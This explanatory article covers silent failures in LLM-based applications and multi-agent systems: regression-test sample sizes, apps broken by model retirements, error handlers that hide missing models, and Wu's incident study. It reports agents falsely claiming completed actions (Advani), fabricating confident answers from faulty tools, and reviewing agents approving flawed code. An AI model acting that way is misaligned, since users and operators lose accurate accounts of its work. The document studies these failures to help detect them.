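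Comparing the two versions case by case makes the test more sensitive. When both versions answer the same questions, neither can score higher because its questions were easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, two separate averages must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

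### Detecting a three-point fall

Suppose the triage team has a large collection of test tickets with known correct priorities. The old agent always gets 80% of them right, and gets the other 20% right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. After an update, 3% of the tickets go from always right to always wrong, and accuracy falls to 87%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Miller's formula gives the number of tickets:

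n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_old / K + σ²_new / K) / δ²

The two numbers in the first bracket follow from the 5% and the 80%. K is the number of times each version labels each ticket, and δ is the fall of 0.03. σ² is the average variance between runs on the same ticket. A ticket's variance is 0.25 if it is labelled correctly half the time and zero if it is always labelled correctly or always incorrectly, so the average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for both versions. ω² is the variance between tickets in how much accuracy falls. Accuracy falls by 1 for 3% of tickets and by 0 for the rest, so ω² is 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0291.

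With one run per ticket, n = 7.84 × 0.1291 / 0.0009, or about 1,130.

| Test | Tickets per version | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Different tickets for each version, one run each | 1,770 | 1,770 |
| Same tickets, one run each | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| Same tickets, five runs each | 430 | 2,150 |
| Same tickets, ten runs each | 340 | 3,400 |

Using the same tickets cuts the number of runs by more than a third. Repeating tickets requires fewer tickets but more runs, which makes sense if runs are cheap and a person has to decide each ticket's correct priority. Near-copies don't help much, since the team learns little more from 50 tickets about the same outage than from one.

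In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, though the example's assumptions should give 727, because the variance is 1/12, not 1/9. In the discussion of the January fault, a co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, complained that an independent tracker of Claude Code ran only 50 tasks once a day. Under the assumptions of the ticket example, a single comparison of 50 cases would reliably detect a fall only if it were about 20 points or more.

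If the team runs 1,000 tickets once with each version, about 80 will go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The 200 uncertain tickets account for 50 changes in each direction, so the update caused only 30 of the 80 losses. An imbalance as large as 80 to 50 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but the single runs don't show which 30 losses the update caused.

Running each ticket a few times does reveal the damage. With five runs per version, a ticket broken by the update gets five right answers before it and five wrong ones after. A ticket that is normally answered correctly half the time would show this pattern by chance only about once in a thousand times. A set of 100 tickets could therefore reveal three broken ones after 500 runs of each version. This works only because the damage is concentrated in a few tickets. If the update made every ticket 3 percentage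 points less reliable, no single ticket would stand out, and the team would need more than 1,000 runs of each version to detect the fall.

Whether this is affordable depends on the agent. At one cent per label, 1,130 runs cost about $11. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) assumes that one run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15, so 1,130 runs would cost at least $5,650. He recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. He also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. This reduced the number of runs in his experiments by 78%. The experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, so the agents he tested were much cheaper to run than the complex agents he is concerned about.

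### Which answers will change

Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that was best in every setting at predicting which answers an update would spoil, and combining several signs rarely did better than using the best one alone. A team that could predict those answers would need less testing, because it could rerun only those.

One test compared pairs of the new model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. In each pair, the update had made one answer wrong and the other had stayed right. The new model was less confident in the wrong answer 82% to 85% of the time. But the pairs included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and a company usually doesn't know which of its live requests the old model got right. Over all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

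Testing only difficult cases would not be enough either. The old model's confidence gave some warning on multiple-choice questions but little or none on HumanEval. Similarly, in 63.8% of the regressions Ma, Yang and Kästner found, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. Sheng and Lu's signals also require access to a model's probabilities or internal states, so they tested only models with downloadable weights. A team that uses a model through an API usually has to rerun the whole test set.

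## Applications whose language model was withdrawn

Providers also withdraw models altogether. After the shutdown date, requests that name the old model normally return an error, so the change should be hard to miss. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines what happened to open-source applications when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model they used. Most projects switched late, and in some, the application's own code hid the error.

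### Matching code changes to retirements

Kim's evidence is a set of commits, which are saved changes to a project's files, each with a short message from whoever made it. Kim searched GitHub for commit messages from 2024 to September 2026 that combined the name of a retired model with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

Kim then compared them with 46 entries from the providers' retirement lists. A commit matched if its message named the model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim excluded commits by automatic update programs, commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, and commits that switched an application to the model being retired. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

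Two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown for each provider. They judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models and passing mentions of the name. False matches were more common before the shutdown, so counting every match overstated the share of migrations made before it.

Kim corrected for this by reweighting, which raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%). As an illustration, suppose that 280 of 1,000 matched commits came before the shutdown and 720 after it. If 40% of the early commits and 70% of the late ones are genuine migrations, 112 early and 504 late migrations remain, so 82% are late. These two rates are invented, and Kim used separate rates for each provider.

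### Why so many migrations were late

Of the genuine migrations made after a model was shut down, the two readers classed 40% as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as only tidying up a list of models. A late migration therefore does not always mean that the application broke, and some of these applications were probably not in use. Popular projects were no better than obscure ones at migrating on time.

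Applications given longer notice tended to migrate earlier. In Kim's regression, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%. The table shows figures for some of the model retirements, before reweighting.

| Withdrawn model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
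| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The Assistants API, an OpenAI interface for building chat assistants, stands out, but it is a special case. Leaving it meant rewriting code instead of just changing a model name, which may have encouraged planning. It also shut down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim stopped collecting data, and only 27% of late migrations in the study came within a month of a shutdown. If the remaining late migrations happen at the usual pace, the figure of 14% will rise to nearly 40%. The effect of notice is also hard to separate from other differences between the providers, because the shortest notice periods were all Anthropic's.

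The median migration changed only two files, and 94% of migrations edited source code, because developers had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. In 26% of cases, they had to change the name in three or more files. In a chain of agents, missing one of those files could leave one agent calling a model that no longer exists.

Some projects use an abstraction layer, which is software that gives many providers' models a common interface. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had one, and 70% of these were late, compared with 72% of those without. Such a layer makes it easier to change models but does not by itself alert developers that a model is about to be withdrawn. Kim concludes that it makes the repair smaller, but projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines in four files, compared with 8 lines in two files for those without, perhaps because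 the projects without a layer were simpler applications.

### How an error handler hides a missing model

Among 180 genuine migrations, the readers found 14 in which the application had failed silently because an exception handler, the code that runs when an operation fails, had turned the error into what looked like a normal result. One application's AI analysis "had been failing silently in production", according to a commit message, and this had gone on for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

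The 8% figure is uncertain because the sample is small and contains equal numbers from each provider, regardless of their real share of migrations. It probably understates the problem. The data include a silent failure only if somebody noticed it, switched models and mentioned it in the message, so applications still returning the fallback answer are left out.

The triage agent from the ticket example could fail in this way. Its developer might have written:

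```python
def triage(ticket):
    try:
        reply = client.responses.create(
            model="example-model-2025-06-01",
            input=PROMPT + ticket.text)
        return json.loads(reply.output_text)
    except Exception:
        return {"ticket": ticket.id, "priority": 3}
```

The last two lines are meant for brief faults. If one request in a thousand times out, one customer gets a standard reply, which is better than stopping the whole queue. After the model's shutdown, the following happens:

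1. The agent sends a ticket to the model, and the provider returns an error. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to its retired models fail.
2. The provider's client library turns the error into an exception, which would normally stop the program.
3. `except Exception` catches errors of every kind, so the program treats a permanently missing model like a brief timeout.
4. The function returns a valid label, with no sign that a model never read the ticket.
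5. The router sends the standard reply, and the same thing happens with the next ticket.

The output parses and fits the schema. A check on the distribution of labels would raise an alarm at once, because all 1,000 tickets now have priority 3. The test tickets would fail too, but teams usually run such tests after they change something, and here the team has changed nothing. To catch a withdrawal, the tests have to run on a schedule.

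Kim found four kinds of substitute output but did not examine what happens when a second agent receives them, so the right-hand column is an inference.

| Output of the handler | What a downstream agent receives | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An apology | A polite sentence where the answer should be | A strict parser stops, but a language model may summarize the sentence or pass it on |
| An empty result | No findings | The agent concludes that there was nothing to find |
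| Demonstration mode | Realistic sample data | The agent treats invented records as real |
| A constant answer | A valid value | The agent acts on it |

An application meant to identify dog breeds always returned "Golden Retriever", so testing it with a golden retriever would not have revealed the failure.

An empty result is ambiguous even when no model is involved. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a search service two requests that differed only in how they named a job level. The service found 28,417 records with `vp` but none with `vice_president`, because it did not recognize the second term. Both replies had the status code for success and no error field. An agent that received the second reply could reasonably report that no such people exist.

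A constant fallback value can be ambiguous too. *Likert or Not* (2025), a study in which language models rated documents for relevance, gave a document a zero if the request still produced no valid score after three retries. This does little harm when failures are rare, but if the model had been missing, every document would have looked irrelevant, just as all of Cloudflare's visitors looked like bots.

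Kim recommends that handlers around model calls fail loudly. A chat user may still be better off with an apology than a crash, as long as the operator gets an alert. Between agents, the handler could catch only timeouts and let a missing-model error stop the program. Alternatively, it could return an explicit status such as "unavailable", which the next agent's code must treat separately. Failing loudly matters more in a chain because, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) points out, errors there often end up in another model's prompt.

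Coding assistants may be making such handlers more common. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI tools and 955 comparable files by people for code that conceals failures. The scanner flagged exception handling 263 times in the AI-attributed files and 185 times in the human-written ones. Parris suggests that training rewards code that keeps running, but did not test this explanation. The scanner is Parris's own, and some of the code it flags may be intentional.

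### Pinning a version

A developer can usually name a model in two ways. An alias such as `gpt-4o` points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, while a snapshot such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` names one fixed version. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) list using only an alias as one of nine common bad practices, because the model behind it can change without notice. They recommend naming a snapshot instead, which is called pinning, and recording which snapshot produced each result.

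Pinning prevents the kind of drift that affected users of GPT-4 in 2023, but the model still runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can switch it off. A developer can indefinitely keep an old copy of an ordinary software library or a model with downloadable weights, but not of a rented model. According to OpenAI, the snapshot that Chenail-Larcher and colleagues use in their example will shut down on 14 January 2027.

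For rented models, pinning replaces gradual changes on unknown dates with one abrupt change on a published date. This is usually an improvement, but only if somebody watches for the date. Among the 118 genuine migrations on which Kim's readers agreed, they found six commits that listed a pinned snapshot as the cause of the failure. Kim treats this as a lower bound because the readers agreed less often on this question than on the others.

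### Switching without measuring the difference

Most projects replaced one model name with another and did little else. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checked or evaluated something. Some teams may have tested the new model without recording it, so the true rates of testing are probably higher.

The study does not establish why so few projects measured the effect, but timing is one likely reason. After the shutdown, a team can no longer run the old model, so unless it saved the old outputs, it cannot compare both models on the same requests, which is the best way to reveal a regression. A team with a broken application also has good reason to restore service before measuring the effect. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models before switching, which a team can do only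 if it starts before the shutdown.

Changing the model name may not restore service. In 7.5% of commits, the message mentioned changed parameters, some of which the replacement model rejected. For example, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise developers to set the temperature explicitly where a model supports it, but Anthropic's newest interface returns an error if a request sets it. The triage agent's handler would catch this error as well, and every ticket would still get a 3. The developer could switch to a working model, see labels coming out and believe that the problem was solved.

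How far these results apply to chains of agents is uncertain. About 78% of the migrations were in applications that simply sent prompts to a model, and 13% were in applications with tools or agents, many of which may have had only one agent. The applications with tools or agents migrated just as late as the simple ones, and their median migration added 63 lines, compared with 6 for the simple ones. All the projects were public, and companies with private code and staff on call may react faster. On the other hand, the search could not find abandoned projects or projects that had switched models without naming the old one.

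### Notice periods and automatic replacement

OpenAI currently promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months for specialized variants. It may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. These periods can be shorter for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but gave no reason for the shorter period. Its list of models now includes a machine-readable shutdown date, so a program can warn a team in advance.

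Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It emails affected customers and lets them export a record of which models they use. Cloud companies that resell its models may set other retirement dates, and Anthropic tells their customers to check those dates instead of relying on an email. Kim adds that an email may also be missed because the account belongs to a contractor who has left. Several commits show that developers learned of a retirement from the error it caused.

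Google has begun to redirect requests for some models to newer ones instead of returning an error. When it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, 11 days after announcing the date, it pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October, it started sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps applications running and avoids the failures that Kim describes, but it brings back the risk that their behaviour will change unnoticed, even if the developer named a specific version.

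Google said in September that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash would go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December. The new model handles tool calls differently and no longer supports some settings, so some requests may fail. If a chain of agents was tuned for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its requests still succeed, it has been running on a different model since 1 December, whether or not its owner read the announcement.

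## Twenty-two silent failures in one working agent system

In the projects Kim studied, error handlers hid failures by returning what a programmer had specified. A language model can hide a failure without such an instruction, because it can write plausible text about almost anything it receives, including an error message. Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (June 2026) documents several cases from a personal-assistant system that had been in constant use since March.

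The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest and a nightly search for connections among the user's notes, and can call models from eight providers. Some jobs pass one model's output to another, forming short chains, while others are ordinary scripts. Wu protected the system with 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and 827 governance checks, which check whether the system follows written rules, such as the rule that every registered job must be on the schedule.

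Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in full. An incident counted if something went wrong for a time while every indicator showed success, or if an alert arrived but contained nothing a person could act on. Wu concedes that others might have classified two or three cases differently.

Wu operates the system with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The two investigated the incidents and sorted them into classes, and Claude helped write the paper. Nobody else classified the incidents independently, so there is no measure of agreement between classifiers. All 22 analyses are public. Wu warns that the frequencies come from one system and may not hold for others.

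### Five classes of failure

Wu groups the incidents by mechanism:

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The operating system or platform behaves differently from what the code expects | Code works on the development machine but not on the one that runs the system |
| Design assumption | One part of the system relies on something that another part does not guarantee | A parser counts lines, and the model leaves one out |
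| Swallowed or diluted error | An error loses its content on the way to a person | A digest fails for two days with "502: Bad Gateway", while the real cause is a used-up free quota |
| Fabrication | A model or a fallback turns a failure into plausible content | A model reports a crisis that never happened |
| Omission and blind spots | Somebody forgets a step, or the diagnostic tool itself fails | A finished job never runs because nobody put it on the schedule |

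The last class is the largest, with eight incidents. Fabrication accounts for only four, but Wu considers it the most dangerous because the user receives convincing text instead of an error.

Ordinary code can also fabricate output. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a fallback script filtered some leftover headings and delivered them as the review. The program always recorded in the job's status file that a model had written the review, even when the script had produced it. The result looked good enough to pass a casual glance for weeks.

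Agents themselves also make false reports of this kind. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. In 45% to 48% of failures on the airline and retail tasks, the agent said it had completed an action when the records showed it had not. The share was 3% on telecom tasks, where the customer also operates some of the equipment.

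### One missing line

One of Wu's jobs prompted a model for a list with three lines per item, and a parser identified each field by counting lines. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up one place, and users received messages with the item separator as the title.

Suppose each item consists of a separator, a source and a title, and the model forgets the second item's source:

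| Line | Model's output | How the parser reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `---` | Separator |
| 2 | City Gazette | Source |
| 3 | Bridge reopens | Title |
| 4 | `---` | Separator |
| 5 | Storm closes port | Source |
| 6 | `---` | Title |
| 7 | Health Weekly | Separator |
| 8 | Clinic extends hours | Source |
| 9 | `---` | Title |

From the second item on, every title is a row of dashes and every source is a headline. Both fields still contain text, so a schema that requires two non-empty strings accepts these items.

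The format changed by chance, without anyone updating the model or editing the prompt. This can happen whenever a model follows an instruction only most of the time. If a model omits one line in 500, a 20-item digest, which has 60 lines, goes wrong about 11% of the time, so a developer who tests it three or four times will probably see nothing unusual.

A parser that looked for labels such as `title:` would have lost one field and read the others correctly. Wu made parsing by label a rule for the whole system and wrote a program that searches the code for parsers that count lines.

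Unit tests tend to miss such faults because the developer who makes the wrong assumption also writes the sample input. In a later incident of the same class, 12 tests passed with a heading format that the real calling program never produced. Meanwhile, the live system divided its messages into three groups instead of four.

### How an encoding error became a platform crisis

The clearest case of fabrication began with a single malformed character. The nightly job sent about 290 notes to a model in separate calls and stored what it extracted. A final model call then looked for connections among the results. One night, the following happened:

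1. Text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, of the kind used for emoji. Half a code is not valid text, and the program that was writing the request to the model crashed partway through.
2. This left a truncated request, which the adapter, the component that forwards requests to a model provider, rejected with an "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" message.
3. A logging function printed the message to standard output, the channel that the script also used to return its results.
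4. The calling script took everything on that channel to be extracted material and saved it in a cache.
5. The final model call read the cache. Its prompt asked for signals that connected different subjects, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

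Wu's explanation is that a platform problem is the most probable story to fit a set of error codes. Kim's data didn't show what a second model does when it receives an error message as ordinary input, but in this system the second model treated the message as news.

A simplified version of the code shows how small the fault was:

```bash
log() { echo "$1"; }          # prints to standard output
signals=$(extract "$note")    # saves everything printed there
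```

Changing the first command to `echo "$1" >&2` sends the message to standard error, a second channel that the next line does not capture. Wu considers this the decisive fix, though the system also gained a filter for malformed characters, a rule for handling encoding errors and a warning in the prompt.

In another incident, a monitoring program's alert ended up in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's disk permissions.

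Correct input can still cause errors if the model isn't told what the input is for. The evening digest once received as background a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had been released, announced the release and invented a source for it.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found three separate causes in nearly every incident. The trigger is the event that starts it. The amplifier is a flaw in the system's design that lets the damage spread, and the concealer is a missing or faulty safeguard that hides the damage from people.

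In the Hugging Face incident, the malformed character triggered the failure, and the shared output channel amplified it by carrying an error message into the data. The failure stayed hidden because nothing checked whether the cached text had come from a note, and because the final model could turn error messages into fluent prose.

This division helps decide what to repair. If Wu had only removed malformed characters, the job would have worked the next night, but a timeout or an exhausted quota could later have put a different error message into the cache. The system's owner can't list every possible trigger, but can list the amplifiers and concealers because they are part of the system's own code. Repairing the output channel stops all errors of this kind from entering the data.

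The same reasoning applies to the line parser, where the omitted line was the trigger and counting lines was the amplifier. Asking the model more firmly for three lines would make the trigger rarer, but a parser that reads labels limits the damage when the model still omits one.

Wu reports that every failure that recurred had been repaired only at the trigger. But the three causes are not always easy to separate, and the people who classified them had also chosen the repairs.

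### Who noticed, and after how long

The incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The shortest began when an agent finished a task and saved its notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated this as an ordinary file name, but the system reserved it for a control file. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code before delivery, so the user's messages received empty replies for 13 hours.

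The longest failure involved backups to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before discovering that macOS was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. It had also denied access to the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

How long a failure lasted depended more on where it occurred than on how complicated the code was. Tests and the next run usually exposed ordinary bugs, while faults in schedules, permissions and the monitoring itself could last for weeks. Like Kim's data, these data omit failures that nobody noticed, so the true maximum may be well above 60 days, which is about the length of the study.

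A person reading the system's messages found about 70% of the failures, often because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, because a bug that a test caught never became a silent incident and so was not counted. The 70% figure is more informative, because governance checks and automatic output reviews could have found the same failures and mostly did not. However, that figure depends on an unusually attentive user, who set aside half an hour a week to read the messages critically. User complaints also led Anthropic to the regressions in Claude Code.

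Wu then examined whether the governance checks already in place could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning for only two. For 12 of the incidents, no check covered that kind of problem. The count of zero prevented incidents is largely a result of how the incidents were selected, because a failure that the checks had prevented would not be on the list. It doesn't measure how many failures the checks did prevent.

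New checks added after the incidents would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring, counting those blocked only in part. Wu and Claude designed each check for a known incident and judged for themselves whether it worked, so a high figure is expected. Like regression tests, the checks protect against repeats of past failures.

### Larger collections of failures

Other researchers have collected many more failures but knew less about each system. The latest version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,642 execution traces, or step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent systems. It sorts the failures into 14 types. Human experts developed the types on a smaller set of traces, and a language model then labelled most of the traces.

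*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists how often each type of failure occurred. Its figures add up to about 44% from the system's design, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from checking the work. The most common type was repeating a step, at 15.7%. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of cases, the type closest to a router that guesses what "urgency: 1" means. Another 9.1% were incorrect verifications. Some checking agents looked only at superficial features, such as whether the code compiled.

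None of the 14 types is a change in an upstream component, because the researchers did not follow each system through updates. Bai, Waseem and colleagues add in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) that such classifications depend on failures with a visible sign, such as a crash or an unfinished task.

They looked instead for security flaws in code that had passed its tests. They gave the same 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, four with several agents and three with one, and collected 1,030 usable traces. An automatic security scan and a risk score flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. In 42 of these, the agent had left a dangerous function call in place. One researcher classified most of the cases, and a second independently classified 35 with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.71, where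 1 is perfect).

Bai and colleagues also traced where each flaw first appeared. One task required code that lets a user read files only from a permitted folder. The planning agent divided the work into reading the file and formatting the reply, but did not mention the restriction. The engineering agent followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's path without checking the result. The reviewing agent approved the program after confirming that it did what the plan described.

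Of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent systems, 87 began with a planner or designer and then got past a reviewer. Bai and colleagues suggest that handoffs preserve a program's functional requirements better than its security requirements. If the first agent leaves a requirement out, the later agents have little reason to add it.

The study can't show whether reviewing agents are useful, because it collected only flaws that survived to the final patch. Flaws that a reviewer found and removed are missing, just as bugs caught by unit tests are missing from Wu's incidents. Judging the reviewers would require knowing how many flaws they caught.

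Multi-agent systems failed silently in about 19% of their planned runs, and single agents in about 12%. The difference may be partly because some multi-agent systems also generated unrequested material, such as configuration files, that contained new flaws. The researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of certain failures, so neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary programming work.

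Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 944 problems reported in 21 projects. In one case, a manager agent passed a structured object to a component whose schema required plain text. The schema rejected the object with an error, so a developer could report the exact mismatch. Collections like this contain few silent failures, because somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it.

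### How far the older rates still apply

Cemri and colleagues found that the seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are a poor guide to how often a current system fails, because different systems worked on different tasks and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Bai's study is recent, but every system in it used GPT-4o-mini, another old model. On 26 tasks, at least three systems produced the same kind of flaw, which may reflect the shared model as much as the way the agents worked together.

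Cemri's types of failure apply to newer models better than the rates do. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to agents running on newer models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps, the most frequent type in the older study, were common in both groups (71% and 59% for Gemini), so they are a weak sign of failure.

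Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar contrast in debates, where several agents discuss a question over multiple rounds. They used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to correct an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones.

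The second difference is partly true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something. But the first result matters for any system with several agents. Mistakes are normal even in successful runs, so a low error rate in each agent matters less than whether later steps can detect and repair earlier mistakes. A debate gives agents several chances to do this, while a simple chain may give them only one.

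### Keeping errors out of the data

Most of Wu's defences are meant to keep failures from reaching a model as ordinary text. Diagnostic messages must go to standard error, and a program checks all the code for violations of this rule. Alerts carry a tag, and the system removes them from the chat history before the model sees it. Agents can no longer write their own text into control files such as `HEARTBEAT.md`.

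Wu published the search programs as a package, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, for other projects to use. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists searches for log messages that pollute standard output and for error handlers that silently discard an exception. Each project has to supply the patterns that suit its own code.

These searches are useful because fixing a mistake in one place doesn't prevent it from appearing elsewhere. Two days after Wu corrected a missing import statement in one script, an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight others, and an error handler in each script hid it. Wu reports that no type of failure has returned once a program was searching for it, though the system has been running for only a few months.

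Some unwanted text will still reach a model, so Wu also labels where information comes from. Wu assigns each source one of five credibility levels, and the model must mark any claim that links different subjects as either strong evidence or weak association. These labels could have marked the list of papers in the evening digest as background, with no suggestion that the user's project had been released.

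After these changes, the forms of speculation Wu had targeted, such as long chains of supposed causes, fell by 53% to 92% in the nightly job. There was no comparison with an unchanged version, and the new prompts specifically discouraged these patterns. The fall is stronger evidence that the model followed its instructions than that its remaining claims were true.

Wu also has a model review the previous day's messages. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it read only a sample of some texts and wrongly reported that they had been cut off. A reviewing model therefore needs the same protection against bad input as the models it checks.

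### Breaking the system to test its checks

When a check never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the check may not be working. Wu's system contained 67 checks that had been doing nothing for months. Their code was stored in one field, but the program that ran them read a differently named field. It found an empty string, ran it without error and recorded a pass each time.

Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule that a new check was supposed to enforce. The check still passed. Wu now has to test every new check by introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then removing the fault. This procedure also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

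The company with the ticket queue could have done the same by reversing the priority scale in a test copy. It would then have learned which of its four checks protected it from such an edit before anybody made one by accident.

A suitable test for the Hugging Face incident would put an error message into the cache and check whether the nightly job stops. Testing only whether the program accepts malformed characters would confirm that the trigger was fixed but leave the rest of the path untested.

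*MAS-FIRE* (2026), which Meiklejohn summarizes, used a similar method to compare whole systems, introducing 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems running GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Systems that went back over their work were much more resilient than simple pipelines, which were very vulnerable. When one agent was told to trust another unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully.

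Deliberately breaking a system tests only the faults that somebody has thought of. Wu and Claude later tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten based on earlier incidents and six on suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16, but only after the first attempt had revealed gaps and Wu had added more checks. The 12 incidents that no check covered would have been hard to include in such an exercise before they happened.

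New defences can also cause failures. A program that Wu built to keep the job schedule in line with the list of registered jobs caused three incidents. A helper meant to retry failed operations instead silently stopped twenty scripts partway through. Wu now tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one.

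## Experiments on whether agents notice wrong but well-formed inputs

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice that a tool call has gone wrong. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

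Instructing models to check every result did not help. Two of the models were also run with this instruction, and together they still noticed only about 60% of the wrong values. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts. The models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the best available. In a separate test, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident invented answer. The paper traces these answers to the moment when the agent first accepted the bad data.

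### Fifteen services and three kinds of flawed request

Some widely used services return wrong results with no sign of an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent flawed requests to 15 public services that researchers use. Some requests had a plausible but wrong filter name, some had a typo in a filter value, and some asked for more records per page than the service allows.

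| Service | Wrong filter name | Typing error in a value | Page too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub search, iNaturalist | Ignored | Ignored | Cut short |
| Europe PMC | Ignored | Ignored | Error |
| ChEMBL | Ignored | Error | Cut short |
| DataCite, GBIF | Ignored | Used as typed | Cut short |
| Zenodo | Ignored | Used as typed | Error |
| NCBI Gene, arXiv | Ignored | Used as typed | Delivered in full |
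| UniProtKB | Ignored | Error | Error |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Error | Error | Cut short |
| Crossref, OpenAlex, openFDA | Error | Error | Error |
| Semantic Scholar | Error | Not measured | Not measured |

"Ignored" and "cut short" are the silent failures, in which the service returns code 200 (success) with a result that does not answer the request. Eleven of the 15 services did this for at least one kind of request. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. The same failure would occur if a service renamed a filter and an agent kept using the old name.

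### Agents that report a number they have reason to doubt

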